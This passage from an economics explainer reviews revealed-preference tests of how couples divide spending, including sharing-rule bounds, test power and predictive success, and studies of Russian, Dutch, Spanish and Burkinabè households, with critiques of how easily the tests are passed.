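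Suppose the bread is in the middle, so that Ana prefers the milk to it and Ben prefers the cheese to it. In week 1, constraint 6 limits Ana's share to what her milk would have cost, at most 10 euros, and Ben's to what his cheese would have cost, at most 1 euro. The shares can therefore total at most 11 euros, but the couple spent 12. Putting the milk in the middle fails in the same way. With the cheese in the middle, each share in week 3 can be up to 6 euros, so the two can add up to the 10 euros the couple spent. The record passes if, for example, Ana gets all the bread, Ben gets all the milk and they split the cheese equally.

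### Shared goods

For a shared good, the unknowns are the members' personalized prices instead of their quantities, and the first constraint requires these prices to add up to the market price. The constraints stay linear because each unknown price is multiplied by a known quantity. A household can have both kinds of goods, such as private clothing and shared heating.

Cherchye and colleagues note that each good must be entirely private or entirely shared. If Ana and Ben use fuel both for family trips and for driving to work alone, the constraints are no longer linear. The economist can instead test CARP with a program that contains only the z variables, though it doesn't show who consumed what. If the couple chose s when it could have afforded t, for example, zᴬₛₜ + zᴮₛₜ must be at least 1. If it could have afforded t and u together, zᴬₜₛ can't exceed zᴮₛᵤ, so if Ana prefers t to s, Ben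 must prefer s to u.

### From a test to bounds on the shares

The same constraints can narrow down how the couple divided its money. The economist uses the solver to find the smallest and largest values of Ana's share ρᴬₜ that satisfy all the constraints. Any division that fits the record must give her a share between these two bounds.

In the worked record, each member's share in week 3 must be below 6 euros. Since the couple spent 10 euros, Ana's share was between 4 and 6 euros. For weeks 1 and 2, suppose she is the one who prefers the bread. Her share in week 2 must be less than what her portion of the cheese would have cost that week. She got less than 60 percent of the cheese, and the price was 1 euro, so her share was below 60 cents. By the same reasoning, Ben's share in week 1 was below 60 cents, and Ana's was above 11.40 euros. If the couple had shared all three goods, the limit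 would have been 1 euro instead of 60 cents, because Ana would have consumed the whole unit of cheese.

However, the record does not show which member prefers the bread. If Ben does, the shares in weeks 1 and 2 are reversed. The solver would therefore report bounds of 0 and 12 euros for Ana's share in week 1, although every value between 0.60 and 11.40 euros is impossible.

One assignable quantity resolves this. If a diary shows that Ana ate a tenth of the bread in week 1, she must be the member who prefers bread, since the member who doesn't got less than a twentieth. The lower bound on her share for that week then rises from 0 to 11.40 euros.

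Another observation can also tighten the bounds, because it adds constraints without removing any. Suppose that in a fourth week the couple buys 0.9 units of bread at 13 euros per unit, when milk costs 10 euros and cheese 1. Given the diary, Ana must prefer this smaller amount of bread to her portion of the cheese. The bread would have cost 5.40 euros in week 3, so the upper bound on her share that week falls from 6 euros to 5.40.

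The economist can also test assumptions about how the couple divides its money. If the program requires each member to get at least a tenth of the spending every week, it has no solution for the worked record.

These bounds are narrow because prices change drastically and the couple's choices violate GARP in every pair of weeks. If total purchases satisfy GARP and there are no assignable quantities, the bounds are always 0 and 100 percent, because Ana could have received any fixed fraction of every purchase. This applies to most of the Russian couples in the 2009 study, so useful bounds for them would require information about who consumed what.

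### Bounds from estimated demand

In *Sharing rule identification for general collective consumption models* (2012), Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues made up for the shortage of observations by first estimating a demand function. For each couple, they then used a computer to search for two hypothetical situations that would bound the members' shares, as weeks 1 and 2 do for week 3 in the worked record.

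Suppose that in one situation the couple would buy bundle A, although it could afford bundle B and its actual purchase together. In a second situation it would buy B, although it could afford A and its actual purchase together. Then one member must prefer A to the actual purchase, and the other must prefer B to it. Neither member's actual share can exceed what their preferred bundle would cost at actual prices. The method does not use longer chains of comparisons, which would be much harder to compute.

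Cherchye and colleagues applied it to 865 observations of childless American couples in which both partners had jobs. They divided each couple's full income, which includes the value of leisure at each person's own wage, and assumed that each partner's leisure is private. That assumption already gives simple bounds, since each partner's share must be at least the value of their own leisure and at most that value plus the couple's total spending on consumption. The table gives the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the woman's share, in percentage points of full income.

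| Information used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure only | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Revealed preference, demand estimated without a set formula | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| Revealed preference, quadratic almost ideal demand system | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| The same system with the collective model's rank-one condition | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Choosing a formula for demand made little difference to the average width of the bounds, but adding the rank-one condition reduced it by almost two thirds. The final bounds were less than 5 points apart for more than three quarters of the couples, though they were 61 points apart for one couple.

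The average width of 3.4 points overstates the method's precision, because leisure makes up most of full income and was already assigned. The part in doubt averaged 17.5 points, so the method left about a fifth of it unresolved. The estimated demand function also has statistical error. When Cherchye and colleagues repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the bounds had standard deviations of 3 to 5 points, about as large as the average distance between them.

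Even so, the bounds were narrow enough to show how much household averages can understate individual poverty. About 11 percent of the couples fell below a poverty line set at 60 percent of median full income, but between 16 and 21 percent of individuals were poor, meaning that their own share was below half that line. Some of this gap may come from valuing leisure at each person's wage, which lowers the measured share of a low-paid partner.

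The results also depended on treating leisure as private and assigned. When the economists allowed every good, including leisure, to be private, shared or both, the bounds were generally too wide to be useful. They attribute this to the limited size of the data set, since in theory the bounds can be arbitrarily narrow even without information on which goods are private and who consumes them.

### Near misses and measurement error

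The exact program rejects a couple's choices if they miss the conditions by even one cent. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2008) adapted two of Varian's methods to allow for small errors in *Nonparametric tests of collectively rational consumption behavior*.

One method allows for imperfect choices by extending Afriat's efficiency index, e, to couples. In the program for private goods, it multiplies the shares in constraints 4 and 6 by e, which keeps the constraints linear for any given e. If a couple buys only bread, then only milk, then only cheese, each time when that good costs 2.10 euros and the other two cost 1 euro each, the index is 0.48 when the choices are treated as one person's and 0.95 when they are treated as two people's. One person would have had to waste more than half the budget to make these choices, while an efficient couple would have had to waste only about 5 percent.

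The other method allows for errors in the data. The economist finds the smallest changes to the recorded quantities that would make the data pass the test, and rejects the model only if these changes are larger than plausible recording errors. This requires some idea of how accurate the survey is.

Allowing for error also widens the bounds on the shares, because more divisions then fit the record. In the worked example, setting e to 0.95 widens the range for Ana's share in week 3 from 4–6 euros to about 3.68–6.32 euros.

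## What the tests found in household data, and how easily they are passed

The Russian study by Cherchye and colleagues was the first to test the general collective model on real purchases without assuming a particular formula for demand. Its data come from the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey, a national survey of how economic reforms affected living standards. Interviewers returned to the same dwellings in each round, so households that did not move were observed repeatedly. The study covers 1994 to 2003, except for 1997 and 1999, which have no data, and so has eight observations per household, each covering one week.

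### Singles and couples in Russia

The sample consists of 108 people living alone and 148 couples with no children or other relatives at home. Cherchye and colleagues kept only households that took part in all eight rounds and whose adults all had jobs, since people who stop working may start to want different goods. They sorted purchases into 21 categories, including bread, potatoes, eggs, alcohol, clothing, car fuel and rent, and used average prices for each region. Many of the categories are foods, which took up about 40 percent of the average budget.

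All 108 singles satisfied GARP, but 31 couples, or 21 percent, violated it. Every couple passed the collective test. Both tests compared each household's choices only with one another, so the results do not depend on different couples having the same tastes.

The difference between singles and couples is unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups had been equally likely to fail, the probability that all 31 failures would be couples would have been less than one in ten million. The Canadian study had found the same contrast using a formula for demand. Cherchye and colleagues infer from the singles' results that individual tastes stayed constant over the period, and interpret the couples' violations as shifts in bargaining power.

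The collective result is less impressive because most of the couples could not have failed. The 117 couples that satisfied GARP passed automatically. In 21 of the other 31, only two observations were involved in a violation, and two observations can never contradict the collective model. Of the remaining ten couples, eight had three relevant observations, one had four and one had five.

### What random choices would have done

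A pass means little if almost any choices would have passed. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how easily a test is passed by simulating households that choose at random among the bundles that use up their budget, an idea he took from Gary Becker. The power of a test is the probability that such a household fails it. Power depends heavily on the budgets. If a household could afford everything in one week that it could afford in another, and more, its choices in those two weeks alone cannot violate GARP.

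Cherchye and colleagues had to adapt the method because households often bought nothing in a category during the survey week, whereas ordinary random draws almost never produce a zero. If a couple bought fish in two of its eight weeks, it had a one-in-four chance of buying fish in each simulated week. The researchers drew a random number for each good bought in a simulated week, then scaled these numbers so that total spending matched what the couple had really spent that week. They repeated this 1,000 times for each household.

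The study reports two measures of power. One is the average percentage of households that fail when they choose at random. The other is the percentage of the 1,000 simulated samples in which at least one of the 148 households fails.

### Giving each member a minimum share

Every couple also passed the dictatorship condition, so each record certainly fits the collective model. Cherchye and colleagues then tested how much more they could require of the couples, using restricted models in which each member gets at least a share *a* of the spending at every observation. This share might be the least that either member would accept without leaving.

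The test used the simple divisions described earlier, in which one member gets exactly the fraction *a* of every good, the other gets the rest, and the two can swap fractions between observations. With eight observations, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the larger share. A couple passes if at least one of these assignments gives both members a record that satisfies GARP.

Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success combines the results for real and random households in one number, the pass rate of the actual data minus the pass rate of random choices. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, recommend it because a pass alone could mean either that the theory succeeds or that its conditions rule out very little. The measure is close to 100 percentage points if everyone passes a test that random choices almost always fail. It is zero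 if the model does no better than chance, and negative if real households fail more often than random ones.

For the unitary model, 79.05 percent of the couples passed, compared with 87.37 percent of random households, so predictive success is −8.32 points. The table gives the same calculation for the other models, using the failure rates in the study.

| Minimum share *a* | Couples that failed | Share of couples that failed | Random households that failed | Predictive success, in points | Random samples with at least one failure |
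|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as GARP) | 31 | 20.95% | 12.63% | −8.32 | 100% |
| 0.495 | 19 | 12.84% | 11.74% | −1.10 | 100% |
| 0.49 | 16 | 10.81% | 10.17% | −0.64 | 100% |
| 0.47 | 5 | 3.38% | 5.89% | +2.51 | 100% |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.68% | 4.05% | +3.37 | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 2.15% | +2.15 | 96.3% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0.77% | +0.77 | 68.8% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.32% | +0.32 | 38.3% |
| 0 (dictatorship) | 0 | 0% | 0.05% | +0.05 | 7.5% |

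The unitary model does worse than chance, since 31 of the 148 couples violated GARP and about 19 would have if they had chosen at random. A couple can do worse than random when power shifts between the partners, as Ana and Ben did when her share fell from 90 to 10 percent.

The highest predictive success for a restricted model is 3.37 points, at *a* = 0.45. If the couples had chosen at random, about six would have failed the test at that value, but only one did. That result would be fairly unlikely by chance if the economists had chosen 0.45 in advance, but it is the best of the models they tried. Under dictatorship, predictive success is practically zero. It is no higher for the general collective model, because any record that the general model rejects also fails the dictatorship condition. The general test would therefore reject at most about one in 2,000 households choosing at random.

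The failures at high values of *a* do not prove that a couple's shares were unequal. Version B of the bread and milk example violates GARP, but if Ana gets five litres of milk in week 1 and three loaves and four litres of milk in week 2, and Ben gets everything else, each spends 10 euros in both weeks and makes consistent choices. Cherchye and colleagues treat the model with equal shares as indistinguishable from the unitary model, which is correct for the condition they tested, where each member gets half of every good, but not for equal incomes in general.

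### How large were the violations?

The table also shows that many of the GARP violations were small. If a couple passes at a given *a*, its Afriat efficiency index must be at least *a*/(1 − *a*). With e set to this value, a comparison counts only if the other bundle cost at most *a*/(1 − *a*) of what the couple spent. Each member could then have afforded their own part of the other bundle, even if they had the smaller share in the week of the choice and the larger share in the other week. Any remaining contradiction in the couple's choices would therefore also appear in each member's choices.

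Of the 31 couples that violated GARP, 12 passed at *a* = 0.495, which means an index of at least 0.98, and 15 passed at *a* = 0.49, which means an index of at least 0.96. By Varian's 95 percent convention, about half of them each count as a single buyer who makes small mistakes. Slight carelessness would explain these couples' choices as well as a slight shift in power would.

### The case for judging the sample as a whole

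Cherchye and colleagues knew that power was low for individual households. They argue that the sample-level measure deserves more weight because they accept a model only if every household passes. By this measure, the model with *a* = 0.4 is demanding. A sample of random choices would have contained at least one failure 96.3 percent of the time, and the real sample contained none. They concede that household-level power matters more for other purposes, such as estimating the members' shares or predicting what a couple will buy. They conclude that the results provide "strong evidence in favor of models focusing on intrahousehold decision making".

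But the sample-level figure adds almost nothing to the household-level one. If each of 148 households has a 2.15 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9785¹⁴⁸, or 96 percent. With ten times as many households, it would be almost exactly 100 percent, although the test would be no harder for any household to pass.

A sample with no failures at *a* = 0.4 is good evidence that the couples did not all choose at random, but many of them could have. If a quarter had chosen at random and the rest had fitted the model, there would still have been a 45 percent chance of seeing no failures. For the general model, having no failures is not even good evidence of that, because a sample made up entirely of random choosers would pass the dictatorship condition more than nine times out of ten.

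The study gives good evidence that couples differ from singles in some way, but very little evidence that the couples were efficient. Cherchye and colleagues attribute the test's low power partly to having only eight observations per household and no information about who consumed what. Better data could reduce both limitations.

They also tried to raise the test's power by limiting when the shares could change. They divided each couple's observations chronologically into stretches that satisfy GARP, and let the shares change only between stretches. For seven couples, the third observation conflicted with the first two, so the shares could change only once, between observations 2 and 3. In this version, random choices failed in 10.43 percent of households even under dictatorship, while all the real couples passed. Predictive success rose to about 10 points.

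The improvement is mostly illusory, because the dates of the changes come from the same choices being tested. A couple with two stretches passes the dictatorship version automatically, since Ana can decide in one and Ben in the other. For the 117 couples with a single stretch, the new test is just GARP, which they had already passed. The random choices apparently had to use the dates found in the real couples' records. If dates had been fitted to each random record too, few would have failed. A fair test would take the dates from outside the purchase data, such as the year one partner's wage rose sharply.

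### When the statistical test is at fault

Dauphin and colleagues also explain why couples pass the usual ratio test of distribution factors so easily. The test relies on a theorem by Bourguignon and colleagues, which assumes that at least one factor affects every good. Dauphin and colleagues know of only two studies using this test, or its one-good-at-a-time version, whose data meet the assumption.

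When a factor has almost no effect on some good and that effect is the denominator of the ratio, a tiny change in its estimate changes the ratio enormously. The ratio's margin of error becomes so wide that the test can't distinguish it from the ratio for any other good, so the household passes. The usual statistical procedure, the Wald test, can also give conflicting results on the same data. The conditions a/b = c/d and ad = bc are equivalent, but the test can accept one and reject the other.

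The all-or-nothing check avoids both problems because an economist can run it separately for each good, without computing a ratio. It also doesn't require the factors to vary continuously, which matters because the most convincing factors are randomly assigned policies that a household either receives or does not.

In *How Falsifiable is the Collective Model?*, Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix (2015) use data from a field survey that one of them conducted in Burkina Faso in 1999. They explain that tradition there prescribes how each spouse should behave, which may prevent couples from reaching efficient agreements. Households with two wives may also face jealousy and rivalry. These households have three potential decision makers, and therefore two independent Pareto weights. A test needs at least three distribution factors and four goods to reject efficiency in them.

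Dauphin and colleagues estimated demand with the quadratic almost ideal demand system, which the Canadian study also used. To double-check the rejections from their own test, they tested the rank of the matrix of all the factors' effects, using repeated random resampling because the sample was small. This test also rejected efficiency, both for monogamous couples and for households with two wives. The researchers could not use the one-good-at-a-time method because they lacked a strong outside source of variation in spending, and they suspect that other studies have had this problem without reporting it.

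The rejections still depend on the formula for demand and on how well the distribution factors measure power. Rangel and Thomas (2019), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, also studied farm households in Burkina Faso, but their consumption tests did not reject efficiency, even for households with several wives, as long as the model allowed more than two decision-makers. Whether spending in such households is efficient therefore remains unsettled.

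### Do people keep their tastes when they form a couple?

The comparison between singles and couples is most useful if people have the same preferences whether or not they live with a partner. Economists often assume this so that they can use singles' choices to infer the unobserved preferences of husbands and wives. Hubner (2026) tests the assumption in *It's complicated* without following anyone into or out of a relationship.

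Comparing singles directly with couples would be misleading even if nobody's tastes changed, because people who like going out, for example, might be more likely to stay single. Hubner therefore asks whether the choices of all the singles and couples, taken together, could come from people whose tastes do not depend on their relationship.

The method uses three goods and three observations per household, the minimum needed to reject the collective model. For single people, it checks at each observation whether the person could have afforded each of the two bundles they bought at the other observations. These six yes-or-no comparisons give 2⁶ = 64 possible types. For couples, it also checks at each observation whether they could have afforded both other bundles together. This adds three comparisons, giving 2⁹ = 512 types.

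Hubner then combines each type of couple with each type of single man and single woman, and checks whether the two singles' preferences could explain the couple's choices. Under CARP, if the man prefers bundle t to bundle s and the woman prefers u to s, the couple would not have bought s when it could have afforded t and u together. Only 2,996 of the 2,097,152 combinations pass the check.

If tastes are stable, some mixture of these 2,996 combinations must reproduce the proportions of each type among the real singles and couples. A computer finds the mixture that comes closest. The test rejects stable tastes if the remaining gap is larger than random sampling would produce. In simulations with 500 households of each kind, the test almost always detected a population in which 15 percent of the combinations were incompatible with stable tastes. With 1,000 of each kind, 5 percent was enough.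 The test has far more power than the Russian study had because it pools all the households instead of testing each one separately.

Hubner applied it to three surveys:

| Survey | Goods | Couples | Singles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2009–2012 | Clothing, food and drink, recreation | 605 | 463 | 0.000 |
| Russia, ten sets of three years, 2005–2014 | Dairy, bread, meat | 252–328 | 212–308 | 0.002–0.176 |
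| Spain, ten sets of three quarters, 1986–1994 | Clothing, food away from home, non-durables | 93–154 | 4–15 | 0.004–0.498 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if tastes were stable. Hubner concludes that all three surveys provide evidence against stable tastes, but only the Dutch result is strong. The p-value was below 0.05 for only two of the ten sets of Russian years, and the Spanish samples contain so few singles that many types are missing by chance.

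When Hubner compared only Dutch people of similar age and education, the test still rejected stable tastes for all three age groups without a college degree, but among college graduates only for those aged 40 to 60. The results were more mixed for housing, transport and energy, which couples partly share. For these goods Hubner had to assume that every couple saves the same fraction by sharing, so a rejection could also mean that couples differ in how much they share.

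This weakens one step in the Russian study. The singles' consistent choices made it plausible that people's tastes were constant, but those choices are weaker evidence about the couples if partnered people have different tastes from singles. Some of the couples' GARP violations might then come from changing tastes instead of changing power.

In the Dutch data, 83 of the 463 singles (18 percent) violated GARP, even with only three observations each. Only seven of the 605 couples failed CARP. CARP, the test used for couples, is much easier to pass than GARP, so these results don't show that couples decide more rationally than people living alone.

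### Couples with children

Adding children makes the model more realistic and the test even easier to pass. In Gauthier's model, both parents care about their own leisure and spending and about their children's welfare, which they produce with money and each parent's time. The sample is 132 Dutch couples with children, each observed three times between 2008 and 2017. Unusually, the survey records how much each parent spends on themselves, so the economist does not have to guess how the couple divides its private goods.

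The model has two sets of conditions. Each parent's choices must satisfy GARP, with children's welfare as a shared good. The couple must also produce that welfare as a profit-maximizing firm would, adding time and money until one more euro's worth of either brings a benefit the parents value at one euro. The second set follows from efficiency, since otherwise the parents could change how they raise their children and both be better off.

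Gauthier did not reject the model, but he also proved that the first set of conditions can't fail unless the economist limits how much the implicit price of children's welfare can vary. Economists observe neither this price nor the amount of welfare, so if a mother's choices seem contradictory, they can always suppose that her children's welfare was valuable enough at the right moments to explain them. Gauthier had to set some limits to run the computation, but he describes the resulting restrictions as possibly mild. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that the parents have consistent preferences.

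The conditions on production are stricter, mainly because the formula Gauthier chose for it requires each input's share of the total cost of raising the children to stay the same over time. If the father's time accounts for a quarter of that cost in one year, it must do so in every year. Real families would almost never meet this condition exactly, so he allowed for errors in the recorded hours and spending, provided they average zero across families.

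The study is more informative about production than about efficiency. Gauthier's 95 percent confidence interval for average returns to scale is 0.27 to 0.405, where 1 would mean constant returns. At these values, doubling the inputs would raise welfare by about 21 to 32 percent, slightly less than the 35 percent he gives. A 10 percent increase in either parent's time, or in spending on the children, raises welfare by only about 1 percent. These estimates take the collective model as given, so their reliability depends on its assumption that the parents decide efficiently.

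## Other explanations of the same choices

In the Russian study, 31 of the 148 couples violated GARP but passed the collective test. Their choices could have come from two efficient partners whose bargaining power shifted, two partners who each spent selfishly, or one decision maker whose tastes changed. Economists have developed tests for several of these alternatives, and some of the best evidence about them comes from sources other than purchases.

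### Partners who do not cooperate

In a noncooperative household, each partner spends their own money as they like and takes the other's purchases as given. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither would gain by changing only their own spending. This outcome can be inefficient only if the partners share some good or one of them cares what the other consumes.

In the earlier heating example, Ana and Ben bought 40 units when each decided alone. Each would then pay the full price of 1 euro for one more unit, so together they value it at twice its price. At the efficient amount of 60 units, their values for one more unit add up to its price.

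Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010), in *Revealed preference analysis of noncooperative household consumption*, turned this difference into a test. As in the efficient model, the test looks for private quantities and personalized prices that make each member's record satisfy GARP. The two personalized prices of a shared good add up to the market price in an efficient couple, whereas the higher of the two equals the market price in a Nash equilibrium. If Ana valued another unit of heating at more than its price, she would buy it, and if both members valued it at less than its price, whoever paid for the heating would buy less. A member whose personalized price for a good is below the market price contributes nothing to that good. A mixed-integer program can check these conditions with one additional binary variable for each shared good at each observation.

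Cherchye and colleagues show that, under revealed-preference conditions, some records of choices fit only the efficient model and others fit only the noncooperative one. Tests based on price responses instead make the noncooperative model look less restrictive, because any demand function that meets the condition for an efficient couple also meets the known condition for a noncooperative one.

Some records fit only the efficient model. Suppose Ana and Ben share everything and buy bread in week 1, milk in week 2 and cheese in week 3. Each week the good they buy costs 7 euros and the other two cost 4 euros each. An efficient couple could make these choices, as the three-good example showed. If Ana and Ben were selfish, one of them, say Ana, would have to value the bread at its full price of 7 euros in week 1. She could have had the milk or the cheese for at most 4 euros, so she likes the bread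 best. By the same reasoning, someone likes the milk best and someone likes the cheese best. These would have to be three different people, so a selfish couple could not make these choices.

The next record, also of shared goods, fits only the noncooperative model. The zeros stand for very small positive numbers.

| | Quantities of goods 1 to 4 | Prices of goods 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 100, 11, 0, 20 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
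| Week 2 | 20, 0, 11, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Week 3 | 5, 10, 10, 5 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Week 4 | 10, 4, 4, 10 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

Suppose that in week 3 Ana pays 10 euros for good 2 and Ben pays 10 euros for good 3. Each could have bought the week 4 quantity of that good for 4 euros, so both prefer the week 3 bundle to the week 4 bundle. In week 4 the couple spent 24 euros, although the week 3 bundle would have cost only 20. Switching to it would have saved Ana 5 euros on good 1 and Ben 5 euros on good 4, but good 3 would have cost 6 euros more. Neither partner's saving alone would have covered that extra 6 euros.

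No other efficient couple could have made these choices either. In weeks 1 and 2 the chosen bundle cost more than all the others together, so each of these two bundles must be one member's favourite. The choices in weeks 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the members must rank those two bundles in opposite orders. One member prefers the week 4 bundle to the week 3 bundle, and the other prefers their own favourite to the week 3 bundle. The couple spent 20 euros in week 3, when it could have bought both of these preferred bundles for 8 + 11 = 19 euros.

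Cherchye and colleagues applied both tests to the 148 Russian couples, treating rent, gas and wood fuel as shared and the other 18 categories as private. The survey does not record who consumed what, so they estimated each partner's consumption from the spending of people living alone. For example, single men spent about five times the share of their budgets on alcohol that single women did, so they assigned five sixths of each couple's alcohol to the man. They then relaxed this assumption by treating only part of each estimated amount as known.

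| Part of the estimate treated as known | Couples that fit the efficient model | Couples that fit the noncooperative model | Median power, efficient and noncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 137 | 136 | 8.7%, 8.7% |
| 90% | 143 | 145 | 4.0%, 3.4% |
| 80% | 147 | 146 | 1.8%, 1.5% |
| 60% | 148 | 148 | 0.2%, 0.2% |

Even with the full estimates, only three couples fit one model and not the other. Eleven couples failed the efficient model and twelve failed the noncooperative one. Random choices would have produced roughly 13 failures in each case, so these data hardly support either model and cannot show which is better. The estimates also assume that people in couples have the same tastes as singles, which Hubner's results call into question.

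Selfish partners can even look like a single decision maker. Suppose Ben gives Ana 10 of his 60 euros in the heating example. She then pays 30 euros for heating instead of 20, and he pays 10 instead of 20. They still have 40 units of heating and 40 euros each for private goods, so nothing has changed. This happens whenever both partners contribute to the same shared good before and after the transfer. Such a couple would pass a test of income pooling without cooperating. The British child allowance changed what families bought, which is therefore evidence against this kind of behaviour as well as against the unitary model.

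### Waste in the fields

Tests on purchases take the household's total spending as given, so a family that wastes part of its income before shopping can still pass if it spends the rest efficiently. Researchers can look for such waste directly in farming.

In Burkina Faso, husbands and wives often farm separate plots. Udry (1995), in *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, compared plots that members of the same household had planted with the same crop in the same year. Each additional kilo of fertilizer raises a plot's harvest by less than the one before, so an efficient household will treat similar plots alike, whoever controls them. Otherwise it could move some fertilizer to the plot that had less, harvest more in total and make both partners better off. This argument does not depend on the partners' tastes or on how they bargain.

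The data come from a survey of 150 households in six villages. Interviewers visited about every ten days during the 1981 to 1983 growing seasons and recorded the work, inputs and harvest on more than 4,600 plots. Yields on women's plots were lower than on similar men's plots by more than 30 percent of the average yield. Households put almost all their manure on men's plots, and women's plots also received much less labour from men and less from children. Udry estimated that households lost about 6 percent of their output by distributing labour and fertilizer this way.

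Women's yields might have been lower because their land was worse. Udry controlled for each plot's size, soil type, location and position on the slope. These data are unusually detailed, but they cannot capture every difference in quality. The yield gap also varied by region, and the Sahelian region, the poorest in the country, had no significant gap. Yields differed far more between households in the same village than between members of the same household, so resources seem to have been distributed better within households than across the village, even if not efficiently.

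The yield gap between men's and women's plots may be due to who heads the household as much as to gender. In Udry's data, household heads also had higher yields than other men in the family, by about 18 percent of the average. *Gender, social norms, and household production in Burkina Faso* reports that heads' plots had higher yields than similar plots owned by others in the household, while men and women who were not heads had similar yields. It attributes this to a local custom for organizing farm work that helps families with problems of trust and information. The lost output may then result from a custom that is useful in other ways.

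These findings are compatible with Rangel and Thomas's consumption tests in Burkina Faso, which did not reject efficiency, because a family can waste fertilizer and still spend its income efficiently.

### Agreements that last

A couple can also make efficient choices each week and still miss opportunities over a lifetime that would benefit them both. Suppose Ana would give up her job to raise their children if Ben promised her an equal share of his later income. Both might be better off. But once she has lost her earning power, Ben could demand a new agreement, and if she expects that, she may keep her job.

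A couple that can commit itself sets its Pareto weights once and keeps them. Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in *Consume now or later?*, describe such a couple as maximizing the sum, over all periods t, of

aᵗ⁻¹·u_A + ω·bᵗ⁻¹·u_B,

where u_A and u_B are the members' utilities in period t, and ω is Ben's fixed weight relative to Ana's. The discount factors a and b are numbers between 0 and 1, and are higher for more patient people.

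If Ana and Ben are equally patient, they plan like one consistent person. Otherwise, the less patient partner's share of the total weight falls over time, even though ω never changes. Suppose ω is 1, and Ana's yearly discount factor is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.9. After five years, her utility is multiplied by 0.33 and his by 0.59, so her share has fallen from 50 to 36 percent. Their purchases can then violate GARP even if they keep to their agreement. Ana accepted the arrangement because she got more in the early years, but after five years she would gain from renegotiating it.

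To test whether a couple plans like one person, Adams and colleagues look for a utility number uₜ for each period and a single discount factor d such that

uₛ − uₜ ≤ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) / dᵗ⁻¹

for every pair of periods, after adjusting prices for interest. These are the Afriat inequalities with λₜ fixed at 1/dᵗ⁻¹. In Afriat's theorem, λₜ can be any positive number, but a planner who can save and borrow freely will move money to the period in which it is worth most, which leaves no such freedom.

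Of 2,083 Spanish couples observed for four quarters, only 14 percent passed the test, which is about the rate at which random choices would pass. When the economists let the partners' discount rates differ, 97.2 percent of the couples fit the model. Part of this improvement comes from weaker conditions, because the economists can also choose how the partners divided their private goods and what each would have paid for the shared ones.

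Small errors in the data can make a household fail such strict conditions. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, simulated households that planned consistently but reported their consumption with errors, and the exact test rejected 79 percent of them. Their own test assumes that reported total spending is correct on average across households, so it allows people to understate their spending on one category if they overstate it on another. The test rejects the model only if no errors of this kind could explain the data.

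The economists applied the method to 185 singles and 2,004 couples from the same Spanish survey. The exact test had rejected consistent planning for 84 percent of the singles and 90 percent of the couples. After allowing for measurement error, they could no longer reject it for singles (p = 0.17), but they still rejected it for couples (p < 10⁻¹²). They suggest that couples look inconsistent because their choices combine two people's preferences.

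The difference in sample size could also explain this contrast. The test statistic was 6.5 for singles and 71 for couples, but there were 11 times as many couples. When a model is false, a statistic of this kind grows roughly in proportion to the sample, and here it is about 0.035 per household in both groups. A sample of 185 couples, the same size as the singles sample, might have passed too. However, Adams and colleagues found in their exact test that singles fit the model significantly better than couples.

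Aguiar and Kashaev then tested the model with fixed weights and separate discount factors on couples. For each pair of periods, they added Ana's inequality to Ben's. The unobserved private quantities and personalized prices drop out of the sum, leaving only the couple's total purchases. Any couple that fits the model satisfies these combined inequalities, but other couples can satisfy them too. The test did not reject the combined inequalities, with a p-value above 0.9999.

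This is weak evidence that couples keep to fixed weights. The combined conditions may be very easy to satisfy. The economists also could not reject a single planner for couples when they allowed for uncertainty about future income (p = 0.25), though again they tested only some of the model's conditions. Adams and colleagues note that earlier tests, which assumed a formula for preferences, tended to reject fixed weights.

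### One person with several rankings

The collective model's mathematics does not require the members to be separate people. If Ana and Ben take turns deciding, the record of their choices is the same as that of one person with two moods.

Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler studied this possibility in 2002 for choices from menus, meaning lists of options without prices. In one of their examples, a diner orders salmon over steak, then switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves frog's legs. The diner never wants frog's legs, but takes them as a sign of a better restaurant. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices, but two rankings do. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proved that one ranking per option is always enough to explain any choices from a finite set of options, because a ranking with salmon at the top explains every choice of salmon.

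Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen (2015) modeled a person as several selves whose utilities combine into one overall score. They counted how often the person's choices depart from a single ranking and found that, under an assumption about how the scores scale, five utility functions per departure are generally enough to explain the choices. A theory of several selves therefore rules out very little unless it limits the number of selves or when each one decides.

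In *Choice via Dual Ownership*, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) allow only two decision makers. Each menu has one owner, who picks their own favourite from it. The two owners can be two people or two sides of one person. The evidence for a second owner is a choice that changes when other options are removed from the menu, even though the option first chosen is still available. A single ranking cannot produce both choices, so the two menus must have different owners.

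The theory is easier to test if it specifies who chooses from which menus. Suppose a child chooses from small menus and a parent takes over once the menu is large enough. Control can then pass from child to parent only once as options are added, so a second reversal would rule out this arrangement.

Even when the choices are consistent with two owners, it may be impossible to tell how each owner ranks the options. Under another rule that Bhardwaj and LiCalzi study, the owner whose favourite is ranked higher by the other makes the decision. If the options form four groups and the owners disagree only about the order within each group, eight different pairs of rankings lead to the same choices.

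The selves can also be one person at different times. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, consider a person who gives extra weight to the present and so may plan to save next week but spend the money when the time comes. Purchase data show what the person did but not what they planned. Economists often treat this week's self and next week's self as players in a game, where the first anticipates what the second will do.

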